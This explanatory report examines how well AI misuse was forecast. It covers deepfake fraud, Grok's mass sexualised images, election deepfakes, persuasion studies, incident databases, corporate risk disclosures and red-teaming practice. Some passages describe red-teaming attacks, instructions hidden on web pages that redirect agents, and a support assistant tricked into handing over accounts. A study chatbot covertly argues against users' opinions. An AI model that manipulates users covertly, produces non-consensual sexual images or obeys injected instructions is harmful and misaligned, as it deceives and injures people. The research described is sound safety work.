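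In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions because it forecast misuse. According to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It released them in stages over nine months and watched for misuse between releases. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, says that academic language researchers reacted largely negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity.

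When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had shown that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, and people surveyed by Cornell University gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. But OpenAI had found only talk of misusing GPT-2 on the public forums it monitored. Solaiman and colleagues suspected that media coverage had prompted much of this talk, which had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that monitoring forums would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

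The critics were therefore probably right about GPT-2, but OpenAI was right about later products. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was still hard to get convincing text from the model without a lot of human oversight. They expected that someone would eventually build an easy-to-use public service for producing text in bulk, which unskilled people could misuse, but they could not say when. OpenAI opened such a service to developers in 2020. In May 2024 it reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, and that none of the campaigns had reached a large audience.

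In August 2020, University College London published a ranking of crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. It came from a two-day workshop in February 2019 with 31 people, of whom 14 were academics, 10 worked in government, defence or policing, and 7 came from companies. They worked in small groups and rated each crime on harm to victims ($H$), the criminal's profit or other gain ($P$), how achievable it was ($A$) and how hard it would be to stop ($D$). The organisers put the four ratings on a common scale and combined them:

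$$\text{threat} = \min(A + D,\; H + P)$$

A crime therefore had to score high on both sums to rank near the top. One that scored 2 for being easy to commit and hard to stop, but −1 for harm and profit, had a threat score of −1.

UCL announced in *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) that impersonation by fake audio or video ranked first among AI crime threats. The other five crimes in the top group were tailored phishing, large-scale blackmail, AI-written fake news, attacks with driverless vehicles and disruption of AI-controlled systems. News of GPT-2 broke during the workshop, and the organisers later cited it as a reason to think AI-written fake news was achievable, so the UCL ranking and OpenAI's warning aren't independent forecasts of fake news.

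AI-assisted stalking was in the lowest group. The participants accepted that it does great damage to its victims, but rated its harm as low because it targets one person at a time and, in their view, could not be done on a large scale. None of the 18 categories they rated was specifically about sexual images made without consent.

### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

The forecasts of impersonation fraud came true. In 2019, criminals reportedly imitated an executive's voice to persuade the head of a British energy company to transfer about $243,000. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were fake. *Progress Without Compass* (2026), a report from the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI), cites the Arup case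 and a failed attempt to impersonate the head of the advertising group WPP.

The Hong Kong fraud came six years after Brundage and colleagues suggested that chatbots might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. The UCL participants also foresaw the method, but expected thieves to find individuals easier to deceive than institutions. Their example was someone posing as an elderly couple's child. Criminals have since used cloned voices in this way too, but the best-known losses are from companies, perhaps because those losses are larger and more likely to make the news.

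It isn't clear how common such fraud is. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* reports that a workshop in Britain in March 2025 discussed actual AI crimes, some involving losses of tens of millions of pounds. But a victim who hears a familiar voice on the phone often can't tell whether the caller used AI or imitated the voice without it, so police figures probably miss some AI cases and include others that didn't involve AI.

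By late 2019, programmers had used GPT-2 to build tools for completing code, correcting grammar and writing fiction, while the forum users OpenAI was watching had apparently not written any code for misuse. This doesn't fit UNICRI's argument that criminals often adopt technology faster than legitimate businesses because they aren't held back by regulation or the need to keep customers' trust. One possible explanation is that criminals need a reliable product as much as businesses do.

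### Sexual deepfakes

Deepfakes got their name in late 2017, when Reddit users began swapping women's faces into pornographic videos. Brundage and colleagues, who had almost finished their report, added a paragraph about the videos. They treated them as an early sign that people might stop believing what they see, and credited Reddit and other sites with slowing their spread. They did not discuss the harm to the women in the videos, although their definition of malicious use included attacks on individuals.

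Deeptrace, a security company in Amsterdam, published the first large count of deepfake videos in 2019. *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) found 14,678 online, 96% of them pornographic. The four largest websites devoted to deepfake pornography had 134 million views, although the oldest dated only from February 2018. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, every pornographic deepfake in the count showed a woman. Tech Times (2019) reported that some sellers would make a video for as little as $3.

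Tech Times also quoted Henry Ajder, Deeptrace's head of research analysis, as saying that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" and that many people were forgetting a harm that was already happening. Cox similarly wrote in Vice that people were still using deepfakes mainly for their original purpose, to harass women. Fortune (2019) noted evidence that fraudsters and political groups were starting to use the technology too.

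The researchers counted videos, not victims or losses, so the 96% figure does not show that pornography caused 96% of the harm. One convincing fake of a finance director can cost a company millions. Pornographic deepfakes are also easy to find on dedicated websites, whereas a fraudster has good reason to delete a fake after using it. Still, listing sexual deepfakes as a harm in 2019 required no foresight, and anyone who started from existing cases would have ranked them near the top.

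### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In August 2025, xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode that could produce nudity. On 14 August, a coalition of consumer and privacy groups asked American regulators to investigate it. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), said the mode was helping users make intimate images of people without their consent. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women and minors* (2026), campaigners had warned that xAI was one small step from unleashing "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

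That step came in late December 2025, four and a half months after the letter. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a new feature let X users alter photographs. Users could ask Grok to put a woman in a bikini, and it would post the altered picture publicly.

The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts over the following days, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. Its journalists used two AI models to classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children over 11 days. According to the New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, the group took a random sample of 20,000 images, found about 65% of them sexualised,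 and applied that share to everything Grok had posted.

The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Any mistakes in classifying the images would add to that uncertainty.

It is also unclear how many of the 3 million images showed real people who had not agreed to them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group did not look at users' requests, so its figure includes pictures of imaginary people. The OECD's incident entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) still describes all 3 million as non-consensual. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used a different measure and found people in minimal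 clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. All three analyses found sexualised or barely clothed people in around half of the images, so there is little doubt about the scale.

The campaigners had correctly predicted the kind of harm, the victims and, loosely, the scale. Their forecast was more useful than most because it concerned a particular product and came while xAI could still easily change the product. Three experts told Reuters that xAI had ignored such warnings. The federation's coalition had asked for an investigation in August, and the federation had to ask the authorities again in January (Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs*).

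Apps for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, but users had to find one, sometimes pay for it, and publish the result somewhere else. X put the tool under every photograph and published the result automatically. As a result, an offence committed against one person at a time reached a scale that the UCL participants had thought impossible for stalking. They were right that each offender usually has only a few victims, but a popular product can have a very large number of offenders.

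xAI imposed limits only after the outcry. On 9 January it restricted image editing to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. Eight US senators and the attorneys general of 35 states wrote to demand information or action, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026). Nine Reuters journalists then tested the separate Grok chatbot and found that it still produced sexualised images after they had told it that the people shown did not consent (Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*).

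The filters xAI added in January seem to have helped. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, researchers told WIRED that requests to undress people now succeeded less often. But users could still get explicit videos by describing what they wanted indirectly. If the filters reduced this misuse, xAI could probably have prevented much of it by adding them before the launch.

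The European Union has since banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. That was 11 months after the images spread widely on X and seven years after Deeptrace published its count. It is too early to judge whether the ban works.

### Were the election warnings wrong or early?

Many people expected deepfakes to disrupt elections in 2024, when a large part of the world's population could vote. In one serious attempt that January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had commissioned the call, and regulators fined him $6 million.

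AI fakes made up a small part of political deception in 2024. Meta said that less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year was made with AI. Meta had an interest in a low figure, and its fact-checkers saw only some of what people posted. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political deepfakes from 2024 and judged that half were not meant to deceive. They also argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. This evidence does not measure the effect on votes, but it does not fit the widespread prediction of a flood of convincing fakes.

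AI was far more visible in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting advertisements made with AI, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, by a count Nieman Lab reported that month. Fortune reported that more than 70% of the 220 such videos the Wesleyan Media Project had found by 11 October did not disclose the use of AI. One showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that the candidate never gave.

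Most of this spending shouldn't count as misuse. A campaign that generates a picture of a factory to avoid paying for stock footage deceives nobody in any important way. The fabricated monologue is much closer to what Brundage and colleagues described in 2018. They were right about the method, but it took more than eight years to become a regular part of American campaigning. Forecasters also worried a great deal about foreign governments and anonymous propagandists, but political groups paid openly for many of the 2026 advertisements. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party accounted for about 90%.

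The warnings were therefore wrong about 2024, but the AI-made political material they predicted did appear later. Nobody has yet shown that this material changed the result of a major election.

### From persuasive chatbots to votes

The strongest evidence that AI could influence elections comes from experiments on persuasion in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who could research the issues in advance and win up to £1,000.

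AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants mostly failed to notice false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones, so a dishonest campaign would lose little by using them.

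These results show what AI can do to someone who agrees to a conversation lasting about 14 minutes and gets paid for it. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again 5 to 10 months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Suppose a campaign persuaded 1% of voters to have such a conversation, which would be a remarkable achievement. Average opinion across the electorate would move by

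$$0.01 \times 12.9 \approx 0.13 \text{ points}$$

at first, and by about 0.02 points after several months. A shift of that size could matter only in an extremely close election, and a change of opinion on one policy need not change anyone's vote.

A chatbot that people already use every day could try to change their political views without first having to persuade them to start a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how well this works in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Their chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the 3,160 participants' opinions had shifted by the equivalent of 1 point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinions by 21 points.

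Hidden manipulation was therefore much weaker than open argument, although part of the reason may be that economic policy rarely comes up when people ask a chatbot for help. A one-point shift across hundreds of millions of users would still be larger than the shift the imaginary campaign achieved. But someone would need to control a very popular chatbot to cause it, so the company that runs the chatbot is a more plausible offender than the outside propagandists in most of the early warnings.

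## How often do published risk lists name the harms that follow?

Measuring how often warnings come true requires many warnings and a record of the harms that followed, so the history of a single product is not enough. Developers and companies have published thousands of statements about AI risk, and several organisations run public databases of reported incidents in which AI systems caused harm. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison so far in *Whose Risks Count?* They found that companies had named the right type of harm beforehand in 44.8% of 1,901 incidents. How much credit the companies deserve depends on how incidents get into the databases and on what counts as naming a harm.

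### How incidents reach a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best-known AI incident databases. Contributors send news articles, legal filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group them by incident. When the paper was written, the database had received 5,866 submissions and listed 1,460 incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news automatically and sorts it with language models. It listed 9,218 incidents, but it processes articles in four-day windows, so a case that newspapers return to weeks later can appear as several incidents.

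A harm has to pass six filters to enter either database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone must notice it, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through 80% of the harms that reached it (an invented figure), about 26% would pass all six. A dramatic case with an English-speaking victim who speaks out is much more likely to get through than a slow or diffuse harm.

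Deliberate misuse is especially hard to count, because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to people's exposure to them, but the data were insufficient. Entries also vary in how much they cover. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, cautions that one product can generate many entries. Conversely, Grok's millions of sexualised images could appear as a single entry.

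A rising count does not necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents depends on three quantities:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per exposure} \times \text{share recorded}$$

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations Americans had in which they sought a chatbot's support over suicide or self-harm, and the share in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. These failures are malfunctions, not misuse, but they show that reported incidents can rise while the failure rate falls. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The estimated number of conversations tripled, but the share with such failures fell from about 60% to 33%.

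Press attention also affects the counts, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that individual cases may attract less of it as AI becomes routine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the databases contain only what became public or was reported voluntarily. Tools that retrieve past incidents for product designers, such as *RiskLens* (2026), probably inherit these gaps. Developers could fill some of them from their own activity logs.

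### What developers and researchers warn about

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers write about with the incidents that journalists report. Rao and colleagues began with Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Many of these models have a model card, where the developer describes the model and its limits. In July 2024, 64,116 of 461,181 cards had a section related to risk, but 52,983 of these sections still contained the unfilled template. Only 9,668 cards described risks. Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from these cards, though many of the mentions were copies.

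The researchers also took 967 risks that a project based at MIT had collected from 43 published frameworks, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They compared all three sources using the same seven categories, four of which are shown in the table.

| Category | Incidents | Researchers' risks | Developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
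| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%), which together accounted for about half of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups tend to overlook malicious use. Some warnings were also too vague to be useful. One developer of a text-to-video model listed the risk as "outputs realistic faces", which describes an ability but not the harm it could cause.

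These shares cannot show whether anyone predicted a given harm for a given product. Suppose the developer of a voice-cloning model warns only about bias, and the developer of a recruitment model warns only about fraud. Criminals then use the cloned voices for fraud, and the recruitment model discriminates against women. Fraud makes up half of the warnings and half of the incidents, so the shares match, although neither developer predicted the harm that occurred with its own model. Now suppose a developer lists nine technical faults and one risk of fraud, and only fraud occurs. Fraud makes up 10% of the warnings and 100% of the incidents, although the developer predicted every harm that occurred.

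Rao and colleagues also did not check whether a card was older than an incident or described the system involved. They included duplicates, so a risk section that hundreds of developers copied was counted hundreds of times. The low figure for malicious use is therefore good evidence of what developers usually write about, but it does not measure recall.

### Incidents involving generative AI

Malicious use is more common in incidents that involve AI generators. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 such incidents by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, using two databases whose editors review each case. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them (40%), more than any other cause. It was the most common cause for systems that produce images, audio or video. For text, false statements by the AI were a common cause.

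Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the AI system, such as a woman shown in a sexual deepfake or a company that paid a fraudster. A developer who learns about problems mainly from customers' complaints could therefore miss much of the harm that generators cause. By contrast, Velázquez and colleagues found that most AI incidents in general harmed the person using the system.

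Li and colleagues attributed only 6 of the 499 incidents to "unanticipated use", meaning a plausible use that the developer had failed to anticipate. News reports rarely reveal what a developer expected, so the researchers may have missed this cause in many of the other 493.

It can also be unclear whose forecast to check. In the cases where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind a fake nude image, the tool was built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Different people developed the model and made the undressing app, and the app's maker intended the harm.

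### Matching incidents to earlier statements

Allmendinger and colleagues came closer to measuring recall by comparing each incident with what the companies involved had already said in reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies whose shares trade in the United States. In the Risk Factors section of its annual report to the SEC, a company must set out its most significant risks. False or incomplete statements can lead to SEC enforcement, lawsuits or even criminal charges, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025).

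The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models, which the researchers checked against a human coder, sorted the incidents and the passages about AI harms into the 24 risk types of the MIT project's classification. The matching then worked as follows:

1. Take an incident. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into letting them take over other people's Instagram accounts.
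2. Identify its risk type, which here is a security weakness in an AI system.
3. Find the last annual report the company filed before the incident, and any quarterly reports since.
4. Count the type as disclosed beforehand if the Risk Factors in those reports mention it. Meta's report of January 2026 did.
5. Check whether the company's next report mentions the type, or whether the company reported the incident itself.

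If an incident involved several companies, a warning from one of them was enough. Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with suitable filings from both before and after the incident.

| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed beforehand | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Not disclosed beforehand | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies disclosed the type of harm before the incident for 62% of system failures, in which an AI system malfunctions, gives false information or comes under attack. They did so for only 1% of social system harms, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. Including types that a company named only after the incident raises these shares to 67% and 2%.

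Even the figures for earlier disclosure probably overstate how well companies forecast misuse at launch, because they count risks disclosed any time before the incident, even if the product was already on sale. For example, the researchers matched a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit five police officers to the company's February 2021 report, which said that Tesla's vehicles "have been involved" in accidents causing death or injury and would be again. The prediction was correct, but Tesla based it on accidents that had already happened.

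After ChatGPT's release, companies also became much more likely to disclose a type of risk before an incident of that type occurred. They had done so in 28% of incidents before 2023 and in 57% since. Their own past incidents do not seem to have been the main reason for the improvement. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 times a company began disclosing a risk type, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year.

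### How closely must a warning match?

Recall depends heavily on how closely a warning must match a harm to count. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison twice, first using the classification's seven broad domains instead of its 24 types, and then counting a warning about any AI harm as a match.

| What counts as a match | Disclosed beforehand | Never disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24 types) | 45% | 50% |
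| Same domain (7 domains) | 53% | 42% |
| Any harm from AI | 71% | 26% |

The gap between technical and social harms shrinks too. With the seven domains, the share of social system harms that companies never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%, partly because a warning about a chatbot's mistakes then counts as a warning about damage to public information in general.

The scores would be lower if a warning had to concern the same kind of system or use as the incident. Two language models independently reread the passages for 94 incidents whose risks companies had disclosed both before and after they occurred. Each model found that a passage described the kind of harm that occurred in 89 cases, but one found that only 46 of the 94 matches concerned the same kind of system or use, and the other found 51. Microsoft, for example, got credit for foreseeing Bing Chat's false statements because it had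 written that "AI algorithms may be flawed". If the sample is typical, companies had given a specific warning for only about 22% to 24% of the 1,901 incidents.

### The figures for deliberate misuse

Malicious use made up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, or roughly 150, mainly because the records list no company for 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents. The victim of a deepfake scam, for example, may never learn which generator the criminal used. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

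Among the matched incidents of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, companies never disclosed the type in 42%. A quarter of the fraud incidents that companies had not disclosed beforehand were disclosed afterwards, so the 42% is the remaining three-quarters. The share disclosed beforehand was therefore about

$$1 - \frac{0.42}{0.75} = 0.44$$

This is close to the average for all harms, although in 2020 the UCL workshop had publicly ranked deepfake impersonation as the top AI crime threat. Companies never disclosed the type of harm in 62 of the 64 disinformation and surveillance incidents.

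Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that fraud often goes undisclosed because the victims bear the loss, and American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. But their categories do not isolate misuse exactly, because they count the hackers' deliberate takeover of Instagram accounts as a system failure.

### Why investors' reports are an imperfect record of foresight

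American law requires a company to disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, a standard called financial materiality. Under impact materiality, a company would also have to disclose harm to other people even if that harm costs the company nothing. American filings therefore tend to mention harm to bystanders only if it could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost sales. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes clearer rules on AI, but its examples of material incidents are also failures that affect the business: faulty models, service outages, errors that require compensating or helping many customers, and loss of access to a supplier's model.

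A company's size also affects what it discloses. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this may be because a single incident is too small to matter to investors in such large companies. Companies also write about risk elsewhere, as Meta did about its camera glasses in its 2022 human rights report. The 50% of incidents whose type companies never disclosed therefore doesn't measure how many they failed to foresee.

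Filings can also make a company look better at forecasting than it is, because a broad list of risks offers some legal protection. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies disclosed cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the disclosures became less useful for predicting breaches. To test for this with AI, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. After shuffling, 54% of system failures still matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 62% before, so the companies' warnings about technical failures were only modestly better than chance by this test. For social system harms, the match rate was 29% after shuffling and 1% before, so chance cannot explain why companies left these out.

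The filings also often omitted victims other than the company. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose type a company disclosed at some point, the relevant passages described harm only to the company, such as lost revenue.

### Precision and consumer devices

None of these studies measured precision, the share of warnings that were followed by the harm they named. Researchers could start with the 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a risk type, and count how many were followed by an incident of that type at the same company within, say, three years. The result would be a minimum, since some harms may not be recorded in a database.

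Without a figure for precision (the share of listed risks that later occurred), it is hard to tell how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from better foresight and how much from longer lists. For example, one passage in Alphabet's annual report of January 2024 mentions eight of the 24 risk types in general terms.

The results also can't be applied directly to consumer devices. AI incident databases are not meant to cover stalking with an ordinary Bluetooth tag or voyeurism with an ordinary camera phone. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. Some sell devices, but Allmendinger and colleagues do not report separate results for devices.

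Matching by risk type would also give full credit to a maker that had expected the wrong kind of offender, as Apple probably did with the AirTag.

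## What does red-teaming before release find, and what does it miss?

AI developers look for misuse mainly by red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Whether red-teaming helps forecast misuse depends on whom the developer recruits, what it asks them to try and what it does with the results.

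### An exercise from start to finish

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of an early red-teaming exercise. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and published the paper three months before ChatGPT opened to the public.

The researchers first chose to test an AI assistant that answers in text. It came in three sizes and four versions, from a plain language model to versions with safeguards against harmful answers. Testers could look for any kind of harm.

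They then recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. The researchers did not know the recruits' expertise, so they could not be sure that someone who asked about explosives could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

The researchers told participants to "make the AI behave badly". They suggested some topics, warned participants about disturbing content and let them choose subjects they could tolerate. They deliberately let participants decide what counted as harmful.

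Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At each turn, the participant saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one, which doubled the chance of catching a bad answer and also produced training data. About 50 people made 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Because the pay was per task, some participants reused one request many times and changed only a word or two.

Participants scored their own attacks from 0 to 4 and rated about 35% as successful. Three reviewers then rescored a sample of 1,000 conversations. Agreement between the reviewers and the participants was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scores to success or failure. A red-teaming success rate therefore depends partly on who scores the attacks.

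To fix the weaknesses, the researchers trained a second model on the participants' choices to rate how harmful an answer was. One safeguard generated 16 answers and kept the two rated least harmful. Another used the ratings to retrain the assistant. Neither prevented every harmful answer. The first made the assistant hardest to attack, though partly because it tended to dodge the question.

After red-teaming, a commercial developer would decide whether to release the product, delay it or restrict it. Ganguli and colleagues were doing research, so they only had to decide whether to publish the attacks. They published them, although they recognised that someone could use the data to train a more harmful model.

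Anthropic's red-teaming exercise left large gaps despite nearly 39,000 attempts. No participant tried to make the assistant write harmful computer code, although its training data included code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, also found successful kinds of attack that appeared nowhere in the participants' conversations.

### How practice has changed

Developers now rely much more on experts. OpenAI recruited more than 50 to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o a year later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the second group spoke 45 languages, came from 29 countries and worked in four phases between March and June 2024. Some exercises have also become public events, such as the one at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, where more than 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues,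 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*).

Programs now generate many of the attacks used in red-teaming. Some exercises also target AI agents, which use software and accounts on a person's behalf. Testers might, for example, check whether instructions hidden on a web page can redirect an agent.

A larger red team does not necessarily have a wider range of experience. Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teaming with the early years of social media, when companies asked their own engineers to judge harmful posts and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the way it chose them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. The main fields of expertise it listed included chemistry and nuclear risks,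 but not fraud or domestic abuse. Apple also failed to consult domestic abuse organisations about the AirTag.

### How much do the instructions matter?

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 past exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined each harm in detail, while others never said what would count as harmful. The researchers then ran an experiment to see how much such differences matter:

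1. They took five sets of real instructions, including the ones Anthropic had given its participants in 2022.
2. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail, which made 45 versions.
3. An AI model followed each version to write 100 attacks, then refined them with a standard method.
4. The researchers tried the attacks on five open-weight models, 22,500 attempts in all. Another AI model judged the 20,812 usable results.

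| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Attacks were sometimes less successful when they named the most alarming harm. On the largest of the five models, 13.9% of attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded, compared with 5.3% of those aimed at one specific weapon. The developer had probably guarded against the specific request more carefully. A team that tests only the most notorious dangers may therefore overestimate a system's safety.

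The kind of harm and the model under attack had real but modest effects on whether attacks succeeded. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, which would raise the average success rate from about 17% to about 20%. A typical change in the model multiplied the odds by 1.31, which would raise the rate to about 21%. The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of model, but all the factors in the analysis together explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

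The evidence about examples, definitions and length is weaker than the evidence about the kind of harm. The researchers varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. No people acted as attackers, and a single AI model judged whether the attacks succeeded. The main patterns did hold when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

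A success rate also doesn't show how many different harms an exercise found. Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions never covered. If a red-team report does not mention stalking, readers can't tell whether the testers looked for it without seeing the instructions.

### Measuring what the AI adds

Red-team exercises usually end once the system produces something harmful. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such exercises do not measure how much more harm a person can do with the AI than with ordinary tools.

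They call this difference harmful capability uplift and measure it with a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

H is how well people perform a task with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and HAI is how well they perform it with the AI as well. A ratio of 1 between the two means the AI adds nothing. The researchers also recommend testing the AI alone, to see whether people contributed anything or just passed on its answer.

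Suppose, with invented numbers, that volunteers try to find out where a consenting actor works, starting from one photograph. With ordinary tools, 20% succeed. With the AI as well, 30% succeed, so

$$U = \frac{0.30}{0.20} = 1.5$$

If 29% had succeeded with ordinary tools, $U$ would be only 1.03. A red team that stopped when the AI first identified the actor's workplace would have reported the same finding in both cases.

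A forecaster still can't predict how much harm will follow from the ratio alone. $U$ is 5 whether the AI raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 or from 10% to 50%. But among 10,000 people who try, the AI would add 40 successes in the first case and 4,000 in the second. The forecaster also needs to know how many people will try, which a laboratory experiment doesn't measure.

If nobody succeeds without the AI and some people succeed with it, the ratio of the success rate with the AI to the rate without it is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has given people an entirely new ability. But one of the published studies they reviewed had only eight people in each group. If none of eight people succeeds at a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

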